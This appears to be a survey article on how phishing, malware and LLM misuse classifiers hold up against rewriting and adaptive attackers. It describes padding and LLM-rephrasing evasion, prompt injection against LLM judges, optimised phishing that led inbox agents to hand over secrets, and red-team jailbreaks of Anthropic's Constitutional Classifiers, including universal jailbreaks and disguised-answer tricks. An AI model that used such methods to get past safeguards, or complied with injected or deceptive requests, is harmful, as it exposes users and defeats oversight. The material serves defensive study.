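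Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, calculated how many words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists, 150 or fewer words would get half of the blocked spam past either filter, without any contact with the filter beforehand. A spammer who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 30 words.

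The 150-word result measures the filter's stability under rewriting, and the 30-word result measures it under attack. The difference between them shows how much the spammer gained from seeing the filter's verdicts. Accuracy on ordinary mail did not predict either result well. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it also gave some words much larger negative weights, and spammers look for such words. Frequent retraining helped in early tests.

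Padding still works against some modern detectors. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) built one that converts an email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how close it is to known phishing. Adding an equal length of legitimate text to each phishing email lowered the detection rate from 86% to 52% when the threshold was chosen using one set of legitimate mail, and from 78% to 25% with another. When the detector instead scored each email in segments of about 500 characters and used the most suspicious segment, the rates fell less, from 82% to 72% and from 77% to 64%.

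### Rephrased phishing

Padding leaves the original message intact, whereas an LLM can replace every sentence. In an early test, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rephrase phishing emails, once from instructions alone and once with three sample rewrites to follow. They gave the results to ordinary filters and to LLMs asked for a verdict. These are the numbers caught out of 400 emails, mostly offers of large sums of money:

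| Judge | Original | Rephrased from instructions | Rephrased from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | 396 | 351 | 349 |
| GPT-4o | 399 | 372 | 365 |
| Llama 3 | 396 | 381 | 367 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 386 | 324 | 311 |

(The published tables appear to swap the counts for phishing and legitimate emails. The figures above correct for this, since only the phishing emails changed.)

Two of these LLMs held up slightly better than Gmail's filter and one did worse, so a model that can discuss an email's purpose does not necessarily give stable verdicts when the email is rewritten. Llama 3's explanations suggest that it relied on tone, a surface feature. It flagged an email warning of a full mailbox, citing the urgency and the suspicious link, but passed the rewritten version because the link came "without creating a sense of urgency", although the email still asked the reader to click.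 In another case, it noted that the sender's address didn't look official but still judged the email "legitimate".

However, GPT-4o was instructed to remove urgency, deadlines and sums of money as well as change the wording, so part of the drop comes from the calmer content. The judges are models from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison for their phishing survey, testing ten released detectors, without retraining them, on different rewrites of the same 1,600 phishing messages. One rewriting method mostly swaps in synonyms, and another lets an LLM rewrite freely while keeping names and similar details consistent. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which account for false alarms. A score of 1 means perfect verdicts, and 0 means verdicts no better than chance.

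| Detector | Type | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | Language model trained on phishing | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | Released email classifier | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | Language model trained to spot malicious prompts | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| XGBoost | Classifier based on writing style | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| SpamAssassin | Traditional spam filter | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| PiMRef | Check against known sender domains | 0.09 | 0.10 |

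ScamLLM's result is the most discouraging for defenders who hope to detect intent, because it was built to recognise malicious purposes and did fairly well only until the rewriting went beyond synonyms. It is meant for chatbot prompts, not emails, which may explain some of the drop. SpamAssassin did better on the freer rewrites, so rewriting doesn't always help the attacker. PiMRef's score hardly changed, but a score of 0.1 is too low to be useful. PiMRef needs a reliable sender address, and the benchmark focuses on message text.

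### Comparing sender, brand and link

If attackers can easily change an email's wording, a detector might do better by ignoring most of it. *PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches between parts of an email instead. Its example is a message from the "HarborView IT Service Desk" whose parts each look routine on their own. The fraud shows only when they are compared, because the sender's domain doesn't belong to HarborView and the link displays a HarborView address but leads somewhere else.

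PhishSigma++ extracts 40 types of item from an email, including header fields, parts of links, brand names and words from fixed lists such as urgency terms. It scores the similarity of each pair of types from 0 to 1, taking the highest result from five simple text comparisons, such as whether one text contains the other or how many words they share. In the HarborView email, for example, the brand and the sender's domain score about 0.05. The scores fill a 40-by-40 grid, except on the diagonal, which records how often each type of item occurs. A search procedure selects the most useful entries, which a linear classifier then uses to label the email.

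Shang and colleagues tested the detector on 29,142 emails, half of them malicious. They then padded the malicious emails until 80% of each body was text from legitimate mail.

| Detector | F1, no padding | F1, 80% padding |
|---|---|---|
| PhishSigma++ | 0.9675 | 0.9579 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.9367 | 0.7284 |
| Word-frequency classifier, refitted | 0.8692 | 0.4956 |
| SpamBayes, a word-based filter | 0.9672 | 0.0243 |

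The contrast with SpamBayes is large but not quite fair, because Shang and colleagues refitted PhishSigma++ on the padded emails and did not refit SpamBayes. They also refitted the other word-based classifier, which makes it a better comparison, and it still lost almost half of its score.

PhishSigma++'s small loss is almost a direct result of its design. Padding doesn't change the headers, links or original urgency words, so nearly everything the detector uses is still there. An LLM could remove the urgency words by rephrasing the email, but this test did not include rephrasing. The relations between items also contributed less than the detector's design suggests. A version that only counted which types of item were present, without comparing them, reached an F1 of 0.9372.

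The padding was not adaptive, since nobody adjusted it to PhishSigma++. Shang and colleagues exclude abuse of authenticated domains, forged headers and disguised links from their scope. They also assume that a phishing attack needs a link, which is a poor assumption for invoice scams, most of which no longer ask for a click. Dana's email has no link, and its lookalike domain resembles Northfield's name, so the comparison of brand and sender would probably find a good match.

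The emails' ages are another reason to doubt the high scores. All the benign emails come from Enron and the SpamAssassin collection, which both date from the early 2000s. More than half of the malicious ones come from Phishing Pot, a public collection that Shang and colleagues downloaded in January 2025. PhishSigma++ relies on mail headers and links, which have changed a great deal since the early 2000s, so like the detector in *AURA*, it may partly have learned to tell old mail from new. Eilertsen and colleagues found that their LLMs also sometimes recognised Enron emails as such, and they removed the emails that revealed their origin.

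Only SpamAssassin supplied emails in both classes. On its emails, PhishSigma++ classified 73% of the spam and 89% of the legitimate mail correctly, compared with about 99% or more on each of the other collections. The resulting 11% false-positive rate would make a filter unusable. Shang and colleagues point out that SpamAssassin's spam is mostly old-fashioned advertising, which is harder for a phishing detector, and this may account for some of the gap. They also concede that their scores may be too high if an email's source predicts its label, and in this dataset it usually does.

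### Rewritten malware and lost goals

Malware authors can have an LLM rewrite their code in the same way. Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026), in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, studied classifiers that sort Android malware into families using a graph of which functions call which others. Accuracy fell by more than 60% in some cases after an LLM rewrote the malware. An LLM can split one function into two or merge several, which changes the graph without changing the behaviour. The graph is therefore largely a surface feature, even though it seems closer than the code's text to what the program does. Training on LLM rewrites made the classifiers up to 10% more robust, which is a small gain compared with the worst losses.

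Rewriting malware can also help it evade commercial products, at least in a small experiment. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) tested three programs and reports that 28 of 63 antivirus engines flagged one of them, a malicious Python program. After a language model rewrote a single function, only 12 or 9 engines did, depending on the model.

A drop like this counts as evasion only if the program still does harm. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used LLMs to rewrite malware source code and found that many variants compiled but no longer worked properly. Its measure of preserved function was about 37% for variants of the ransomware Babuk on one scanning service, and about 55% for another sample. Tran and colleagues told their LLM to preserve each function's behaviour when it produced training examples, but that doesn't guarantee the LLM did so.

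Testers have to check whether the rewrites still work, both those the detector caught and those it missed. Suppose 40 of 100 rewrites get through, but 25 of those 40 are broken, as are 10 of the 60 caught. The true evasion rate is 15 of the 65 working rewrites, or 23%. Skipping the check gives 40%, which makes the detector look worse than it is. Checking only the rewrites that got through gives 15 of 75, or 20%, which understates the evasion rate.

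Someone has to read a rewritten email to check that it still has the same goal, because running it in a sandbox won't show this. Early studies of phishing intent did this by hand, and *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites one that sorted 503 emails by the action they requested. An LLM can read emails at scale, but it may miss the same attacks as the detector. If both miss a softly worded request, the LLM will misclassify the rewrite as harmless, and a successful attack will be discarded from the test. People should therefore read at least a sample of the rewrites that get past the detector.

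The phishing survey shows that it can be hard to tell whether a rewritten attack still has the same goal. The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet or PhishingV3 missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or account than those they caught, and 32 to 39 points less likely to ask for information. Chen and colleagues treat the goal as unchanged and conclude that detectors should model the requested action. That conclusion makes sense if the rewrites made the same requests in milder terms. But some messages may no longer have contained a request, and a detector that let those through was not necessarily wrong.

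### Siblings on both sides of the split

Rewrites can also invalidate a test if versions of the same email end up in both the training and test sets. Hakim and colleagues audited DataPhish 2025, which contains four versions of each of 3,075 emails, one written by a person and three rewritten by LLMs. In an earlier version of their work, they had split the 12,300 emails at random, so 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails (96.1%) had another version of the same email in the training set.

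A random split puts at least one sibling of almost every test email into training. If 70% of emails go into training, the chance that all three siblings of a test email stay out is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The detector caught 99.7% of phishing emails with a sibling in training but only 82.1% of those without one. The second group was small, so the 82.1% is imprecise, but it is the relevant figure for new attacks. The overall score of 99.1% mostly reflected how well the detector recognized siblings of its training emails, as happens with malware families in a shuffled test.

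The remedy is to put each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Removing duplicates within a collection is not enough, because collections also contain copies of each other's emails. On average, 602 of the 900 phishing test emails in DataPhish belonged to families with a near-copy in the Nazario training data. This overlap would have spoiled any test of a detector trained on one collection and tested on the other.

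With the leaks closed, Hakim and colleagues trained detectors on human-written emails and tested them on LLM rewrites from other families. They set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Detection rate, human-written | Detection rate, LLM-rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Classifier using embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Similarity to known phishing, embeddings | 87.6% | 87.7% |
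| Similarity to known phishing, word frequencies | 44.0% | 27.2% |

Rewriting gave attackers no advantage against three of the four detectors. Afane and colleagues did measure losses, but their rewrites were designed to evade filters. The classifier in the top row passed the test using only word frequencies, so passing is not evidence that a detector has found intent-level features. The rewrites may have kept enough of the words typical of attacks.

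Misclassified legitimate mail was the bigger problem. Hakim and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on older public mail, but at those thresholds the trained classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate emails in DataPhish. A test containing only rewritten attacks would not reveal these false positives.

### Relying on one generator

A detector can also pass because it has adapted to the writing patterns of the one LLM that produced the rewrites. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and procedure fixed and changed only the model that wrote the phishing messages. SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's messages. The style-based XGBoost detector caught 87.8%, but its MCC on that set was only 0.20, which suggests many false alarms. SecureNet's MCC ranged from 0.19 on Claude's messages to 0.64 on Llama's, so a tester who used only Llama would have greatly overrated it.

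Given the same prompts, the generators also differed in how often they included direct instructions to visit a page, which appeared in 37% of GPT's messages and 84% of Gemini's. So the way a message requests an action can depend on which model the attacker uses, even though defenders hoped it would stay the same.

Afane and colleagues improved three simple classifiers by 10% to 13% on rephrased emails by adding LLM rewrites to their training data. Such a gain may shrink when attackers switch to a different LLM. Testing the classifiers on rewrites from an LLM that wasn't used to create the training data would show how much of the gain remains.

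A real attacker can revise an attack that fails, but even a varied set of rewrites is fixed in advance. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested filters that screen text for instructions aimed at AI agents. On one benchmark, no fixed attack succeeded against a filter called PIGuard, but 27% of attacks succeeded once they were adapted to it.

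## Testing against attackers who change the story

Rewriting tests keep an attack's request and change its wording. A harder test keeps only the attacker's final goal the same. The attacker can change the pretext, the requested action and the context until the request looks normal. Dana's thief could drop the deadline and the announcement about a new bank, write as if continuing an earlier conversation about the March delivery, and mention the account in passing. The money would still go to the thief. If the attacker also uses the detector's verdicts to choose between stories, the test measures stability under attack.

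### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detection

Security researchers encountered this problem more than twenty years ago, in detectors that judge programs by their behaviour. To open a file or send data, a program has to make a request to the operating system, called a system call. The intrusion detector pH learned which short sequences of system calls a program makes in normal use and reacted to unfamiliar ones. Behaviour seems harder to disguise than code, because an attacker who takes over a program has to do something with it.

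Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, took a file-server attack that pH detected and searched for a version that would do similar harm without producing any unfamiliar sequences. The first search failed because some steps of the original attack never occurred in the server's normal use. They then worked out what the attacker gained from those steps and replaced or dropped them. After a few hours' work, they had a sequence that would raise no alarm. They called this a mimicry attack because the attacker imitates the program's normal behaviour.

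The new version had a slightly different immediate aim, since it gave the attacker a different kind of access to the machine. Wagner and Soto reasoned that an attacker might be just as happy with that access. A defender who had assumed that every attacker must keep the original aim would have defined it too narrowly.

Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against a record of normal behaviour but did not build or run the finished attack, and they studied only one attack, one server program and one detector. They also found a weakness in nearly all such detectors, which recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, much as an email filter might register a request for payment and ignore the account number. They recommended checking such details and keeping the record of normal behaviour as narrow as possible, because an attacker can use anything the detector accepts as normal.

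### How AgentPhishing works

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) ran a comparable test on LLM agents that manage an inbox. An agent receives an email's sender, subject, text and links, and chooses whether to report it, archive it, ignore it, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. It can also draft a reply. Every phishing email tries to obtain a secret, such as a password or an access key. The companies, people and secrets are fictional.

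The attack doesn't optimise single emails. It optimises a set of written instructions from which an LLM generates them. In each of 25 rounds, a second LLM looks at the best instructions so far and at how the agent responded, and proposes one limited edit. The generator writes a fresh batch of phishing and benign emails, the agent handles them, and the edit survives only if it raises the score

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F1).

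D is the detection rate, here the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. C is the compliance rate, the share for which the agent clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. J, which Tan and colleagues call the susceptibility score, is 0 for an agent that makes no mistakes and 1 for one that gets everything wrong.

Without a limit, the search could succeed with emails that no real phisher would send. Another LLM therefore rates a sample of each new batch from 0 to 1 on whether it is plausible, coherent, natural and free of artificial tricks. A batch that averages below 0.70 never reaches the agent. This rule is meant to exclude emails that give the agent orders instead of deceiving it.

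A language model that acts as a judge reads whatever the attacker has written, so instructions in that text are a threat in their own right. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, placed instructions in mock phishing pages and tested four LLMs, each given a simple prompt. The instructions kept the models from returning the correct verdict in 40% to 85% of cases. Their defence, InjectDefuser, marks page content as untrusted, supplies brands' genuine domains and checks the format of the answer. It cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% for GPT-5 but only to 62% for Llama 4, and it raised Gemma 3's false-positive rate from 6.5% to 25.2%.

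### Six agents under attack

All six agents in the main experiment caught every phishing email that Tan and colleagues sampled from old public collections, and complied with none. They also did fairly well on synthetic emails from the unoptimised instructions. Optimisation then separated them (each arrow runs from unoptimised to optimised emails):

| Agent | Susceptibility score | Detection rate | Compliance rate |
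|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.12 → 0.95 | 92% → 0% | 8% → 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 75% → 17% | 8% → 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.15 → 0.65 | 83% → 17% | 0% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.41 | 100% → 45% | 0% → 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.05 → 0.06 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Qwen's 0.95 is the sum of 0.5 for detecting nothing, 0.25 for complying with 83% of the emails, and the full 0.2 from the last term. Qwen flagged no emails, so its F1 was undefined. Tan and colleagues counted it as zero, which they note slightly overstates the score.

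GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the optimised emails but complied with only one in eleven. Part of this gap may arise because a reply that refuses the request still counts as a miss. For someone who delegates an inbox to an agent, the compliance rate matters more than the detection rate.

These results measure stability under attack, since the search used each agent's own responses. They probably exaggerate the damage somewhat, because each agent's final score is the best of 25 rounds and each round tested it on only about a dozen phishing emails. The search therefore favored rounds that scored well partly by chance. The tiny increases for Sonnet and Gemini could easily be due to chance alone.

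Gemini caught everything that the search had produced against Gemini itself, but only 64% of the emails from the instructions optimised against Qwen. Evidently Gemini would miss some stories that 25 rounds of searching hadn't found. A failed search, particularly a short one, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is stable under attack. Sonnet caught every email from all six sets of instructions, which is better evidence, though the batches were small.

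### Nine agents that the attack had never met

Tan and colleagues also wrote one "universal" set of instructions, based on the kinds of persuasion that had accompanied failures in the first experiment. They used it to generate 20 emails, 11 of them phishing, and gave all 20 to each of nine other agents. Nobody had optimised the instructions against these nine, so the experiment tests whether an attack prepared against some agents also works on others. Four of the nine had detection rates below 10%.

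The other five caught between 91% and 100%, but a high detection rate here can be misleading. Because archiving and ignoring count as detection, an agent that files everything away scores 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 took one of the four "safe" actions on all 20 emails, including the nine benign ones. Archiving a routine project update is reasonable, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means that the detection rate alone can't show whether the agent recognised the phishing. Explicit reports are more informative. These counts follow from the published rates:

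| Agent | Phishing emails reported, of 11 | Benign emails reported, of 9 | Phishing emails complied with, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 0 | 10 |

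(Haiku reported every phishing email but also drafted an unsafe reply to one.)

GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 caught nearly all the phishing, partly because they tended to classify any email as suspicious. A user whose assistant reported half of their legitimate email would soon switch it off. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to distinguishing phishing from legitimate email.

### Intent or signs of pressure?

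An LLM scored 180 phishing emails for six principles of persuasion, and Tan and colleagues compared the scores with how the agents responded. Agents missed an email more often when it presented the request as a continuation of work already under way, and somewhat more often when its tone was friendly. They missed it less often when it relied on authority or urgency. The correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.24 in size, where the maximum is 1. They also pool agents that saw different emails, so a style that happened to be common in Qwen's batch would appear to make agents miss more emails, whatever its real effect.

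A follow-up experiment gives firmer evidence, because it changed the framing and kept the kind of request. Tan and colleagues edited the universal instructions in two ways and tested the results on two agents:

| Framing of the request | Gemini 3.5 Flash, detection rate | GPT-5.4, detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation of existing work | 67% | 25% |
| That framing removed | 92% | 58% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 100% |

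Every phishing email in the three rows still asked for a secret, so an agent that had learned to recognise the attacker's intent should have given similar verdicts in each row. But GPT-5.4 went from catching a quarter of the phishing emails to catching all of them when they became pushier. It seems to have relied heavily on surface signs of pressure, and a phisher may benefit from leaving those out.

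The benchmark's rules require every phishing email to ask for a secret and forbid benign emails from doing so. A crude filter that flagged any request for a password or access key would therefore have made no mistakes. The agents that missed almost all the phishing did not treat this sign of intent as a reason for suspicion. But their job was to handle an inbox, not to find phishing, and an agent trying to be helpful may comply with a request that it would have called suspicious if asked.

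It is harder to say whether the successful agents had learned to recognize intent. Sonnet's score of 0.07 implies that it took one of the "safe" actions on as many benign emails as phishing ones, so it may have been watching for requests for secrets or just filing most things away. Haiku's record on the universal emails is the best evidence that an agent can notice a calm request for a secret and leave ordinary mail alone. But those benign emails were easy, and a fairer test would include emails from honest colleagues who really are continuing earlier work and ask for something slightly sensitive.

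The other limits mostly concern how well the results would apply to real inboxes. With 11 or 12 phishing emails in a batch, one email moves the detection rate by eight or nine percentage points. All the attacks were synthetic and consisted of a single message, whereas a real fraudster can exchange several harmless emails first. The old public collections may have been in the models' training data, so the perfect scores on them could partly reflect memorisation, which makes the unoptimised synthetic emails the better baseline.

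The most important limit is that the agents saw only the email itself, so they could not check its story. Some emails referred to a meeting or a ticket that never existed. A real assistant could search the mailbox for it or ask the supposed sender through another channel.

### Personal details that fit, and some that don't

People have the background knowledge that the agents lacked, but it helps them only when the attacker makes a mistake. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them simulated phishing emails with four different amounts of personal information. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

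| Information available to the model | Mean rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Compared with the most basic version, only the fullest one clearly made people more willing to open the link. Among those who would not open it, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, and more chose to delete it. Defenders who rely on employees' reports would therefore hear less about the most carefully tailored attacks.

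The participants explained how they judged plausibility. Accurate details about their work made an email more credible, but a third of the comments about personal details counted against the email, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant whose email mentioned lesson plans replied, "I don't do lesson plans". Comments about the channel were negative even more often (58 of 62), for instance because a real request of that kind would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams.

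So each detail an attacker adds is another chance to make a mistake. A filter can use those mistakes only if it has the correct information, and one with no information about the recipient's job will count the lesson plans as a sign of authenticity. The study included no legitimate mail, so it does not measure how well people distinguish it from phishing. It also does not show how people would act in a real inbox, where nobody has warned them.

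### Checking a request against past correspondence

Shang and colleagues point out that signs of bulk mailing, such as the same template reaching many people, become weak when an attacker writes to one company or employee. The remaining signs are contradictions between who is writing, what the recipient expects and where the links lead. Their detector reads only the email, so it can compare the sender with the link but not with the recipient's expectations. An organisation's old emails could supply some of the missing information about what the recipient expects.

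Liu and colleagues' check on the sender's domain uses outside knowledge, and a calmer tone shouldn't affect it. But an attacker can choose a story that makes no claim the check could disprove. Liu and colleagues exclude messages that claim no identity, such as "Hi, are you available?", from the attacks they try to catch, although a fraud can begin with one.

When an attacker hijacks a real account, the domain is genuine and the recipient may have corresponded with the sender for years. Some earlier systems tried to catch this by learning how and when each employee normally writes, but honest behaviour varies so much that they raised too many false alarms. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such system had a false-positive rate of 1% to 10%. If a company's staff send 20,000 emails a day, even 1% means 200 false alarms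 daily.

Ho and colleagues built a detector with far fewer false alarms, using 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. It looks for emails with links, and its main features are:

- how obscure the linked website is;
- how many people receive the email;
- how unusual that group of recipients is;
- whether the text contains any of about 150 phrases common in phishing.

For the unusual-group feature, the detector compares an email's recipients with those of every email anyone at the organisation sent in the previous month. For each earlier email, it calculates the overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one, and it keeps the highest value. If an email goes to four people and the closest earlier one went to three of them plus someone else, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A low value means nobody at the organisation has recently written to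 a similar group.

The researchers trained the detector on emails from April to June 2018 and tested it on emails from July to October, retraining it each month. The test included 40 organisations that were new to the detector. It caught 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), of which employees had reported only 47. It raised 316 false alarms on 87 million emails. At that rate, the company with 20,000 emails a day would get one false alarm about every two weeks. About three in four alerts were still false, because hijacked accounts are so rare.

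The detector caught hijackers mostly because they sent many people a link to an obscure website, and past correspondence contributed less. In the trained model, the website's obscurity had a weight of 0.42 and the number of recipients 0.34, while the comparison with earlier groups of recipients had only 0.17.

The 87.3% probably overstates how well the detector would do against careful attackers. Ho and colleagues knew about an attack only if somebody reported it or one of their own detectors found it, so a discreet email to two colleagues could go unreported and undetected, and so not be counted as a miss. They also say that attackers might evade the detector by writing to fewer people.

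Writing to fewer colleagues would have sharply reduced the chance of hijacking another account for the attackers in the data. At the median, they hijacked one new account for every 542 colleagues they contacted. At that rate, a hijacker who wrote to only 20 colleagues would gain another account about once in 27 attempts. Even if tailoring the messages tripled the success rate, roughly what it did for clicks in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the hijacker would succeed only about once in nine attempts. An attacker who wants to spread through a company therefore loses a lot by contacting fewer people. An invoice fraudster loses nothing by writing to one person, because the fraud needs only one person to pay.

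Attackers in 2018 also made little use of what they could read in the hijacked mailboxes. Only 13 of 180 incidents used content specific to the victim or organisation, and three addressed the recipient by name. Ho and colleagues suggest that the attackers didn't think tailoring was worth the effort. LLMs have since cut that effort to almost nothing, so the 2018 incidents are a poor guide to what hijackers will do now. Hijackers would also find in the mailbox the accurate details that made emails convincing in Francia and colleagues' survey.

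Some of the hijackers' habits already defeated simpler plausibility checks. They sent 98% of their attacks on weekdays, and more than 80% during the account owner's normal working hours. Replying to a suspicious email doesn't independently verify it when the attacker controls the account. At least one hijacker answered recipients who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, then deleted the traces from the mailbox.

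If Dana's thief broke into Tom's mailbox, Ho and colleagues' detector would have almost no signals to use. The email would go to one person, whom Tom has written to many times, and it would contain no link. The thief could copy the layout of Northfield's last invoice and refer to the real March delivery. Only the account number would be new, and Dana's payment records would show that the firm had never paid into it.

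## Reading red-team results on LLM misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers, which screen people's requests to a language model and its answers, have faced far more persistent attackers than the email agents in Tan and colleagues' tests. AI companies pay red teamers to spend thousands of hours trying to get past them, and publish the results. These tests are some of the best evidence on whether classifiers hold up under attack, but most of the classifiers tested don't try to work out what the user intends.

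### Content and purpose

Many misuse classifiers compare the subject and content of an exchange with written rules. The rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A safety inspector and a poisoner who ask the same forbidden question therefore get the same result.

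OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then classifies the answer against a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI considers signs of malicious intent separately, when it reviews an account's behaviour.

Judging content is especially hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the difference between legitimate and harmful exploit development lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 are meant to block exploit development for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users. They don't cover fraud.

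The red-team results are therefore only partly relevant to whether classifiers can detect intent. Content varies less than wording across attacks, because someone who needs dangerous instructions has to obtain them however they phrase the request. A classifier that reads the model's answers is checking for what the attacker wants. But resisting attacks doesn't show that it can distinguish a malicious user from a benign one who asks the same question. An attacker may also avoid needing a forbidden answer by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts.

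### Constitutional Classifiers and the first bounty

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without safety training wrote questions in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A model also invented new attacks. Training on these examples taught the classifiers to label the same content the same way in many forms.

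One classifier screens the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For the main test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. About 183 actively took part over two months. Their aim was to find a universal jailbreak, one attack method that gets harmful answers to many different questions. They could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons a report answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

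None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

Bounty hunters spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for real use. Compared with the unguarded model, an improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. The rise amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, which is within the range of chance. In an automated test on jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the bounty hunters never attacked it, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is evidence only about the prototype, not the version with the small rise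 in refusals.

The classifiers did less well in a public demo soon afterward. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

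The bounty and the demo involved similar total effort, but one important difference was feedback. An automated grader told demo participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while bounty hunters could normally resubmit a report only once. A real attacker would get neither kind of help and would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. The prototype's readiness to refuse may also have protected it during the bounty.

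### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when classified without the question.

These tricks also made the model less useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This makes evasion less useful to attackers, who get past the classifier but receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find tricks that reduce the model's usefulness less.

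The remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the answer together with it. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. This classifier took 50% more compute than separate prompt and answer classifiers, so the researchers looked for a way to decide which exchanges needed it without using much compute.

They found one inside the guarded model. As a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

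p(harm) = σ(w · aₜ + b).

Here aₜ holds the activations at token t, w the weights and b a constant, while σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed aₜ, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless chemistry before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

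exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the total w · aₜ + b, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all the positions scored. A position with a score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3, so a harmless opening hardly counts. The averaging also prevents one odd token from blocking an answer.

The probe and the exchange classifier make less similar mistakes than two exchange classifiers do, and combining them works better than using either alone. This is possibly because a model has to understand a disguised question to answer it, so its activations may reveal content that the text hides. Both detectors still learn from labels based on content, not the user's purpose.

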